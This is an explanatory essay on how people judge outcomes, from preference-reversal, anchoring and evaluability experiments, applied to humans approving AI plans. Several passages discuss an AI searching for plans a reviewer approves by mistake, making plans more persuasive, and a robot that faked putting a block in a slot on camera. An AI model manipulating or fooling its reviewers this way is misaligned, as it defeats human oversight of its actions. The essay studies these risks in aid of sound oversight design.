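# The Psychology of Judging Outcomes and the Human Approval of AI Plans

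## What does plan approval ask of a human judge?

In plan approval, an AI system proposes a plan and acts only if a person, called the reviewer, accepts it. The reviewer looks at an outcome presentation, which is the text, figures, images or simulation that show what the plan would bring about. Some everyday software already works roughly this way. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run programs for a developer, often have a "plan mode". *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can read a codebase and draft a plan of which files to change and how, which the developer can revise before any editing begins. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows its operator an approval card and can send nothing to the instrument until the operator clicks Approve.

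Writers on AI safety have proposed similar arrangements for far more capable systems. They argue that although nobody can write down in advance everything a good outcome requires, a person may still recognise a bad outcome on seeing it, and refuse. Whether recognising a bad outcome is easier than specifying a good one is in dispute. This is a psychological question, and psychologists have gathered decades of evidence on how people judge the outcomes in front of them.

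### Why a wish is hard to write down

The best-known illustration of the problem is a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A person in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The person has a device called an Outcome Pump, which has no mind and understands no English. It resets time until a specified outcome occurs. To the user, the outcome simply happens, by whatever physically possible route. The user identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, which gives the user the distance they specified.

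That outcome fits the specification exactly. If the user forbids explosions, the mother could instead fall from a window and break her neck. Each patch closes only one route. Yudkowsky lists some of what the user wanted besides distance. The mother should be alive, unburnt and not traumatised, and she should not end up alone on a desert island. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would still count it as a loss. Yudkowsky argues that the first wish sounds safe because people writing it do not even consider the plans they would find most abhorrent. He concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

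Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 to correct a common misreading of the essay. The essay is about how much information human values contain, and so how much a designer would have to get into a system for it to have the right goals. It does not claim that an advanced AI would fail to understand or predict those values.

The story also includes a crude human check. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically carries a huge penalty for futures in which the user presses it. The user sees at once that something terrible has happened and reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls and crushes them before they can press it. They recognized the bad outcome too late to prevent it. Plan approval addresses this by moving the check before the act. It does not by itself address the problem the beam illustrates, which is that a process that selects for the reviewer's response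 can obtain that response without the outcome the reviewer wanted.

### Proposals that rely on recognition

Yudkowsky and others later worked on designs that keep a person involved in the system's decisions, many of them on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (a system with broad abilities) that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can ask its user questions before and during a task, if it can tell that a situation is ambiguous. In Yudkowsky's sketch, people set a short-term objective, and the system describes its plan and the probable consequences. People check these, the system acts, and people look at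 the result before asking for anything else.

The checking stage is part of a larger problem defined in Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*. The system must be able to find an acceptable plan without bad side effects, and the user must be able to verify that it has done so by asking further questions. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* gives the example of an order to cure cancer. A system with no grasp of human intentions might propose a way of removing the cancer that kills the patient, and the user would have to veto it. A system with some background knowledge of human health would need fewer rounds of questions, but if it is right 99% of the time, users may stop checking carefully, or skip the check, when the stakes require a success rate much closer to 100%.

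"Large impact" may be easier to define than "bad impact", which depends heavily on human values. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* therefore suggests that the system could avoid large impacts or bring each one to the user, who would decide which are bad.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different approach in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur usually predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking for it, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the prediction can assume that Hugh has hours, assistants and powerful computers for every small decision. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), develops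 a related idea into a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness.

Hugh rates actions rather than whole futures, because judging the entire future of the universe would take an impossibly capable overseer. Expected outcomes still affect the ratings, since Hugh should rate an action higher if he expects better consequences from it. Arthur is therefore limited by Hugh's judgment, and will pass over a brilliant chess move that looks bad to Hugh. Christiano also accepts that Hugh may give high ratings to actions he does not understand, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find them. He proposes applying the same rule to Arthur's internal reasoning, so that Arthur would not look for Hugh's errors.

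Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In their exchange on Arbital, he worried that the search for approval would find a proposal that the person would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Christiano replied that errors in predicting people mostly lead to ordinary, harmless failures, and that a system predicting his instructions would be unlikely to predict ones that foreseeably led to his death. He agreed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid objections, but thought that such optimisation should never happen. Christiano also objected to the genie on practical grounds, because asking a real person about every medium- or long-term decision would soon become unworkable. The two disagree about how much a powerful search would exploit the reviewer's mistakes. Both designs still use the reviewer's judgment as the standard, whether the system asks for it or predicts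 it.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten waiting times in its emergency department, and the system proposes moving several nurses from the night shift to the evening shift.

The system first predicts how the plan would affect evening waits, night waits, staff departures and costs. Any mistakes in these predictions reach the reviewer uncorrected, because the reviewer has no independent forecast to check them against.

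It then selects what to show. The forecast may contain thousands of details, and the reviewer will read perhaps ten, so the selection reflects a view of what matters to people. Current tools leave out a lot. Felder and colleagues observe that a coding agent's list of steps shows the developer what the agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses. The laboratory agent's card in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* lists the samples it may use, the objective, the budget and the method. These are limits on what the agent may do, so the operator has to imagine the results.

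The forecast must then be described to the judge. The same forecast can appear as "92% of patients seen within four hours" or as "8% wait longer than four hours", in a table or in a simulated waiting room. A presentation can also mislead outright. The discussion on Arbital includes the roboticist Chelsea Finn's account of a robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot. The robot learned to hold the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was really far away.

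Finally the reviewer judges. They accept, reject or ask a question, and a question sends the system back to selecting and describing.

Human judgment formally enters only at this last step, but it can shape the earlier ones if the system has a model of the reviewer. *Advanced nonagent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) distinguishes a "planning oracle" from an ordinary agent. The oracle chooses the plan π₀ that maximises E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan], the expected value assuming people carry the plan out. The agent maximises E[U | do(π₀)], where persuading people is one of the plan's effects, so it gains from making a plan more persuasive while the oracle does not. Restricting the agent to written suggestions changes little, because it can still act on the world through text. A forum commenter, Eli, sketched a system that would show its users plans and outcomes, but left open how to stop its planner from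 finding plans that rank highly because of blind spots in its model of the human.

Even if the system has good intentions, it is hard to draw a principled line between informing a reviewer and manipulating one, because people's goals are partly undetermined and open to influence. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treats this problem as unsolved.

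### Consistency and error

Five terms describe what can go right or wrong with the reviewer's verdict.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure invariance | Equivalent ways of asking (choosing, pricing, rating) give the same order of preference | A reviewer who picks plan A over plan B also gives A the higher score |
| Description invariance | Equivalent descriptions of an outcome get the same verdict | "90 of 100 patients live through surgery" and "10 of 100 die" lead to the same decision |
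| Stability over time | The same question gets the same verdict later, if the reviewer has learned nothing new | A plan that passes on Monday passes on Thursday |
| False approval | Accepting a plan that the reviewer would reject if fully informed | The hospital manager accepts the new rota, unaware that night waits will double |
| False rejection | Refusing a plan that the reviewer would accept if fully informed | The manager refuses the rota after misreading a one-off cost as a yearly one |

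The surgery example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). They regard description invariance as so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) gives a practical test of equivalence. If people recognise two versions of a problem as the same when they see them together, the versions should produce the same preference when seen separately. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who are confident in a choice may still choose differently under another description. A reviewer therefore cannot use how sure they feel to establish that their judgments are consistent.

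The same issue arises when a system predicts the verdict instead of asking for it. In one version of Christiano's rule, the system predicts how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if someone asked him how good it is and gave him a few hours to decide. This fixes the rating scale, the wording and the time allowed. If changing any of these would change Hugh's answer, whoever wrote the question has partly determined the verdict.

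A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A reviewer who accepts every plan is perfectly consistent and never rejects a good plan, but also approves every bad one. For the same reason, an approval rate, such as the 82% that Felder and colleagues cite from one software deployment, does not show whether the plans were good or the review was lax.

Inconsistency guarantees some error. Suppose that reviewers see each plan in two equivalent presentations, and that a share d of the plans gets opposite verdicts. For each of those plans, exactly one verdict matches what the reviewer would decide if fully informed, so the other is wrong. Let b be the share of plans on which both verdicts are wrong. The average error rate across the two presentations is then d/2 + b. If 20% of verdicts flip, at least 10% of verdicts are wrong. Experiments on consistency can measure d but not b.

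This reasoning assumes that a fully informed judge could reach only one verdict on each plan. Christiano noticed that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, which is partly why he preferred "a few hours" as the standard. If people form their preferences as they answer, full information might lead them to different verdicts depending on how they receive it. In those cases, there would be no fact about which verdict was wrong.

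False approvals and false rejections are also not always equally serious. In his Arbital essay, Christiano has Arthur decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and anything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates needless caution 0.995 and still rates driving onto a bridge that collapses 0, crossing keeps its expected rating of 0.99, but staying off rises to about 0.995, so Arthur stays off. A reviewer who says only which option is probably best leaves out that a false approval here would be fatal, while a false rejection would be a nuisance.

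### Five tests

Whether a reviewer's verdict can carry this weight comes down to five questions, each open to experiment:

1. Is the verdict the same whatever the way of asking?
2. Is it the same whatever the wording?
3. Is it the same whenever the reviewer gives it?
4. Does the reviewer notice if someone substitutes a different outcome for the one they chose?
5. Does the verdict match how the people who live with the outcome later judge it?

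A reviewer could pass the first three by following a fixed habit, without paying much attention to the plan. The fourth tests whether the verdict concerns a particular outcome at all. The fifth is the most demanding because it needs evidence from after the decision, often from other people. In the hospital, the manager who approves the rota would need to hear how it worked for patients who arrived at three in the morning.

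## Do people already hold preferences, or build them when asked?

If a reviewer already has a preference about an outcome, choosing, scoring and pricing should all reveal the same preference. This assumption is called procedure invariance. Psychologists first tested it with small gambles, because a gamble's odds and payoffs can be written on one line and an experimenter can calculate its average value.

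### One pair of bets, two answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- **Big-prize bet:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. For the safer bet it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95. For the big-prize bet it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. These values are so close that a person could sensibly prefer either bet. According to the standard theories of choice, though, they should also place a higher value on the bet they prefer.

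In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) reversed and put a higher price on the big-prize bet. The answers across the six pairs were as follows.

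| | Higher price for safer bet | Higher price for big-prize bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose big-prize bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Careless answers would also produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone could do. Suppose that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, however anyone asks, and slips at some fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of consistent answers (top left and bottom right in the table), and b and c the shares of reversals. The slip rates then cancel out, which leaves

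p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side cannot exceed 0.25, but the table gives about 0.29, and their two other experiments also gave values above 0.25. Slips alone therefore cannot explain the pattern, though they may contribute. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of random choice and how people are asked.

The students were not indifferent between the bets either. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and their ratings for choosing the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later contradicted that choice and 3.06 when they later confirmed it.

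The students in that experiment were paid to take part, but the bets were imaginary. In a later one, 14 students played for real winnings. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third round. To make honest pricing the best strategy, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to set an offer for each bet. If the offer matched or beat the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise the student played it. Six of the 14 still reversed at every opportunity, and five reversed sometimes.

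The experimenter then tried to talk these eleven out of it, if necessary by showing them how they could lose money. Suppose a student prices the big-prize bet at $7 and the safer bet at $3.80, but would rather play the safer one. The experimenter sells the student the big-prize bet for $7, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $3.80. The student has lost $3.20 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after seeing this "money pump". The other two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected how they felt.

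### Higher stakes and sceptical economists

Lichtenstein and Slovic moved the experiment to the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), and a professional dealer ran it there for ten weeks. The 44 people who completed the game used their own money, and included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. When they had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they put a higher price on the big-prize bet 81% of the time (185 of 229 cases). When they had chosen the big-prize bet, they put a higher price on the safer one 10% of the time.

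The casino game also included bets that lost money on average, some with a small chance of a very large loss. Players who chose a bet of this kind over one with a likelier but smaller loss then priced it as the worse bet in 76% of cases. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that players named high prices because they wanted to keep the bets and play them, since that habit would have made reversals rarer here. The figure is less reliable than the one for favourable bets, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out about a third of the responses to losing bets.

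Economists had more at stake than psychologists because their theories assume that people already have ordered preferences to reveal. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott set out to show that the result did not matter for economics. They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws. They paid participants according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and checked whether they were pricing the bets as if bargaining. They also considered whether people behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. The reversals persisted. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes what other economists tried next. One team raised the payoffs and widened the gap in expected value between the bets. Another researcher put the cash on a desk in front of the participants, which lowered the rate of reversals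 somewhat, but both studies still found many.

### Why a price favours the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation was that people pricing an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust down for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such natural starting point. In the first experiment, the students' asking prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the big-prize bets and 7 cents below it for the safer ones.

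Slovic and other researchers later developed this into a more general principle called scale compatibility. People give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. When they set a price, the prize is already in dollars, but they have to translate the probability into dollars before they can use it. This takes effort and introduces error. Asking for a dollar figure also draws attention to the dollar figures on the page.

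Several experiments support the principle. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Since some reversals remained, matching units cannot be the whole cause. Reversals also occur without gambling. Offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. Schkade and Johnson (1989) tracked what people looked at on a screen and found that those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

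People also see the bets side by side when they choose but one at a time when they price them, and that difference alone can change their judgment. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that his assessment of the big-prize bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

A reversal could also have a quite different cause. People's preferences might run in a circle, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In that case the problem would lie in the preferences themselves and not in the way of asking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two explanations by adding a sum of cash between the two prices. Take the student who chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.80 and the other at $7, and offer them $5 for certain against each bet in turn:

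- If they prefer the big-prize bet to $5, and $5 to the safer bet, their choices alone form a circle.
- If they prefer $5 to the big-prize bet, they contradict the $7 they said it was worth. They have overpriced it.
- If they prefer the safer bet to $5, they contradict the $3.80. They have underpriced it.

Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. In the other 90%, the price disagreed with the person's choice between the bet and cash. Overpricing of the big-prize bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals. Most of these people ranked the options consistently when choosing, but gave prices that didn't match that ranking. As Slovic points out, "overpricing" means only that the price is higher than the choice implies, so the term doesn't show that the choice is the true preference and the price a mistake.

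### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Like the form of a question, an irrelevant number may change people's answers. In experiments for *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked participants to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price, say whether they would pay it for a product, and then state the most they would pay. Those with higher digits named higher amounts. The digits carried no information about the product's quality, which an asking price in a shop might indicate.

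Each person's later answers were still consistent with one another. People offered more for products they thought better, and in experiments with unpleasant sounds they wanted more money to listen for longer. This pattern is called "coherent arbitrariness" because the starting value is partly accidental, but later values are ordered sensibly around it. Someone looking only at the later answers would take them for evidence of stable preferences. Experience with a product did not reduce the effect.

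Researchers disagree about how large the anchoring effect is. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to repeat the experiment with everyday goods and found very weak effects, as the blogger Jason Collins discusses in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, defended the original. One replication produced a smaller effect in cents, but the effect of a sound's duration was smaller too, so the first number mattered about as much relative to duration. The original p-values were also well below the usual threshold for significance, whereas selective reporting tends to produce p-values just under it.

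Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than in the early reports. Paying people for their answers made no discernible difference. Non-random numbers had larger effects than random ones. This matters for plan approval because any figure an AI system shows a reviewer is likely to look relevant. Some of that larger effect may be reasonable if the figure is informative.

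### Three views of preference

Slovic's article opens with an analogy from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compared three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. This represents the view that values exist, much as body temperature does, and that people report them with some bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them. This represents the view that people often construct a preference while answering, which Tversky and Thaler thought fit the evidence best.

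The experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that people know their preferences directly. It is harder to tell whether people report existing preferences with bias or construct them when asked, because both views predict that answers will change with the question. The difference matters a great deal for plan approval. If reviewers already hold a preference and report it badly, better questions should bring their verdicts closer to it. But if they build the preference while answering, whoever designs the question helps determine what they want.

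### The case for preferences that people discover

Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to make preference reversals disappear, gave the best-known defence of the view that people already hold preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his "discovered preference hypothesis", people have coherent preferences but do not always act on them. Plott argued that their choices may be biased when a task is new, but that with enough incentive and practice they make considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

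Some market experiments fit this account well. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and told them the results immediately. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the predicted reversals were no longer more common than the opposite kind. People who priced bets on their own, outside an auction, had much the same results at first but different ones by the fifth round.

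This shows that a market can make people consistent, but not that it uncovers a preference they already had. A bidder who loses money whenever price and choice disagree has a reason to make them agree, and can do so by changing either one. Practice also does not always make people consistent. The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis around 2000. Sugden (2024) recalls in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that violations of the standard theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience, sometimes in markets.

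Kahneman objected that in Plott's argument, rational choice needs no explanation and psychology explains only the errors. He compared this with a science of vision that studied only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because blur is one of the cues they use to judge distance, so the same mechanism explains both accurate and mistaken judgments.

Kahneman suggested that people who give inconsistent answers sometimes recognise one as more their own. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he described informal observations of people asked whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing either their ticket or the same value in cash. Those asked about the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, but changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket both times. With a problem about saving or losing lives, however,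 people who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt like the true one. Sugden doubts that people have a "true self" to consult.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson offers another defense of the view that people already hold preferences. He argues that people have inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like some things and not others, even things they haven't encountered. For example, someone could be disposed to love a food they have never tasted. Experiments that ask people to choose between unfamiliar or closely matched options would miss these dispositions, and so make preferences look more constructed than they are. This is plausible for tastes, which people can test by trying things, but it helps less when a reviewer must accept or refuse an outcome before anyone has experienced it.

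Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position, arguing that people construct preferences when a domain is new and develop stable ones with experience. Their example is a man buying his first baby stroller. He notices that some are heavier than others but does not know whether to prefer a heavy one for stability or a light one for easy steering. A parent who has pushed a heavy stroller for a year knows which kind she prefers.

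The laboratory experiments used unpleasant noises because nobody had experience of choosing between them. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the participant's pay. The 84 students began in one of four groups. The first read descriptions of noises, the second read the descriptions and heard the noises, the third made easy choices in which one noise was plainly better, and the fourth made hard choices that involved giving up one advantage for another. All the students then compared every possible pair of ten new noises. Preferences developed and stabilised fastest in the group that had made hard choices. In two further studies, making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also increased stability.

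### Preferences that fade after the decision

A preference may feel firm at the moment of decision partly because the process of deciding has strengthened it. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a long commute or a private office, before they saw any offers. The students then chose between two jobs. One paid $800 above the industry average and offered generous holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below average and offered little holiday.

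By the time the students decided, their ratings had shifted to favor the job they chose. They liked its good features more than before and minded its bad ones less. Earlier experiments had found that most of this shift happens before people commit, so they are not just justifying a choice they have already made. The shift may allow people to settle a close decision with confidence.

A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings of three of the four groups of choosers returned to about their starting levels within 10 to 15 minutes. But in the first experiment, the importance that students gave to the dimensions on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and had risen only to 4.75 after a week.

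The jobs were imaginary, and the shifts strengthened people's existing leanings rather than reversing them. A reviewer who looked at a plan again after fifteen minutes would therefore often reach the same verdict, but with less enthusiasm. If the plan had only just passed, that loss of enthusiasm could change the verdict.

### Judging an unfamiliar kind of outcome

A reviewer of AI plans may often be in the same position as the man buying his first stroller. Suppose the hospital's system now proposes letting software decide the order in which doctors see emergency patients. The manager knows what a four-hour wait is like, but may have no idea how much to mind that nobody on the ward can explain to a patient why others went first. They have never had to weigh this against shorter waits, so as they read the plan they will have to work out how much shorter the waits would need to be to make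 up for it.

How the question is asked can then influence the rate the reviewer settles on. If the form asks for the highest yearly fee the software would be worth, scale compatibility implies that the savings in the budget will count for more than in a direct choice between the software and the present system. This prediction extrapolates from bets and delayed payments, and the lower reversal rate with non-cash prizes suggests that the effect is weaker for non-monetary outcomes. The reviewer may even be unsure whether an outcome is good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) found that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

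The auctions that removed reversals combined repetition, quick feedback and a penalty for inconsistency. Someone who approves small code changes all day may work under similar conditions, since a bad edit often causes trouble within minutes. The manager approving a new way of ordering patients has none of them. Practice with hard trade-offs between sample plans might help, as practice did with the noises, but it could also make the manager's later verdicts consistent with a poor first one, particularly if a figure suggested by the system had shaped that first verdict.

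Most of these experiments used options that were close in value, because small influences are easiest to detect there. They give little reason to think a reviewer would accept an obvious disaster because a form asked for a price instead of a choice. The manager's verdict is least dependable when a plan offers a real gain in something familiar, such as waiting times, in exchange for a loss they have never had to value.

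## Why do verdicts change when an outcome is seen beside an alternative?

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students saw both bets when they chose between them, but only one when they named a price. Psychologists call judging options side by side "joint evaluation" and judging one option on its own "separate evaluation".

*Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* found that helping people compare those bets while pricing them did not reduce the reversals, so the missing comparison was probably not the main cause. But other researchers have kept the question the same and changed only what else people could see, and preferences still reversed.

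### The same question about one option or two

Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, ran several of these experiments. In one, reported in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked 112 students to imagine they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could use a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Every student answered the same question about how much salary they would pay.

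Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 a year to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the experienced one, $6,400 less than when students saw both.

In an older experiment on fairness, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked participants to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over a vacant lot between their houses and to judge possible settlements. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes two of these settlements, one giving the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other giving each of them $500. When people saw the two together, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. This is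 weaker evidence than the hiring study because people compared the settlements directly in one condition and used a rating scale in the other.

### A clear number that tells the judge nothing

Hsee's explanation starts from evaluability, his term for how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. A person can understand a value without being able to judge it. For example, a traveller abroad knows how much $50 is, but may have no idea whether it is a good price for a hotel room there. The students in the hiring study knew what good grades looked like at their own university. On a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"), they rated their grasp of the grade average at 3.7 and their grasp of the programming experience at 2.1.

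How much a value affects a judgment then depends on what else the judge knows about the scale. Hsee and colleagues describe three cases:

- **No reference information.** The judge knows only that higher is better. Any value looks roughly neutral, so a graph of the judge's ratings against the values is nearly flat.
- **A known average.** Values above the average look good and values below it look bad, with little difference within each group. The graph resembles a step.
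- **A known best and worst.** The judge can place each value within the range, so the graph slopes upwards all the way.

They tested this on 294 students, who each rated one fictional university applicant from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant had taken an unfamiliar exam. Some students knew nothing about how scores were distributed, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

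| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students weren't told the range of possible exam scores, they rated the worst and best possible applicants almost the same, and the differences among ratings in this condition were not statistically significant. When they were told the range, the gap between those two applicants was about seven times as large. All the students knew that the exam was a good measure of academic potential, so they had reason to care about the score, but they could not use it without knowing the range.

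Verdicts reverse when an option is better on something hard to judge on its own and worse on something easy to judge. In the hiring study, students who saw both candidates judged the experienced one worth $2,000 more in salary than the one with better grades, but when each candidate was seen alone, the experienced one was judged worth $5,900 less. According to the evaluability hypothesis, the main reason is that having written 60 more programs seems to be worth less extra salary when the candidates are seen separately. A student who sees only "70 programs" cannot tell that it is a lot, but can tell without a comparison that grades of 4.9 out of 5 are excellent.

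### Switching the reversal off

If this explanation is right, making the hard attribute easier to judge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD changers (players that hold several discs). One held 5 discs and had a distortion figure of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a figure of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound, and half also read that most models on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The students then named the most they would pay.

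| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the range, which machine they preferred depended on whether they saw one or both. When they were told the range, they preferred the machine with better sound either way. Most of the change came from the price students offered for the 20-disc changer when they saw it alone. All of them saw its 0.01% figure, but those who didn't know this was near the worst on the market offered $256, while those who learned it from one added sentence offered $177.

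A study of televisions worked in the opposite direction. Students saw ratings for picture clarity and warranty, both in meaningless units, and showed no reversal. The reversal appeared once they learned that the warranty figure was in months, which made it easier to judge than clarity. The importance of clarity and warranty had not changed, so it is hard to explain the result by saying that people attend to whatever matters most to them.

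A range can also mislead, because its width affects how large a difference looks. Hsee and colleagues give the example of test scores of 610 and 590, which seem further apart to someone who believes that scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who believes they run from 400 to 800. They cite work by Beattie and Baron in which the width had this effect only with unfamiliar things, which are the things a judge needs a range to evaluate.

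### When the worse option wins

In the hiring study, either candidate could reasonably be the better choice. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, removed that ambiguity by using pairs in which one option was worth more than the other.

In one study, 69 students said what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. Students who saw both servings offered $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered $1.66 for the larger and $2.26 for the smaller. The quantities were printed on the page, but few people know whether 8 ounces is generous, whereas anyone can see that a cup isn't full. The pattern was the same with life-size drawings that didn't list the quantities.

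Another 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger.

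Hsee points out that the students who saw only one set did not knowingly prefer the worse one, since they did not know the other existed. He also expected the effect to disappear for experts. Someone who sells ice cream knows what 8 ounces is worth and does not need to judge by how full the cup is.

Hsee and colleagues suggest that people who see a problem alone compare it with others of its kind. In a study by Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, people who saw one problem at a time rated cyanide fishing around coral reefs as more important than multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. People who saw both problems together rated the cancer as more important. On this account, cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological problem, while the cancer seems minor for a threat to human health.

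The same weakness can hide large differences in scale. In a 1992 study by Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average amount barely changed with the number of birds: $80 to save 2,000 a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Later work found people more sensitive to scale when the same person valued several amounts.

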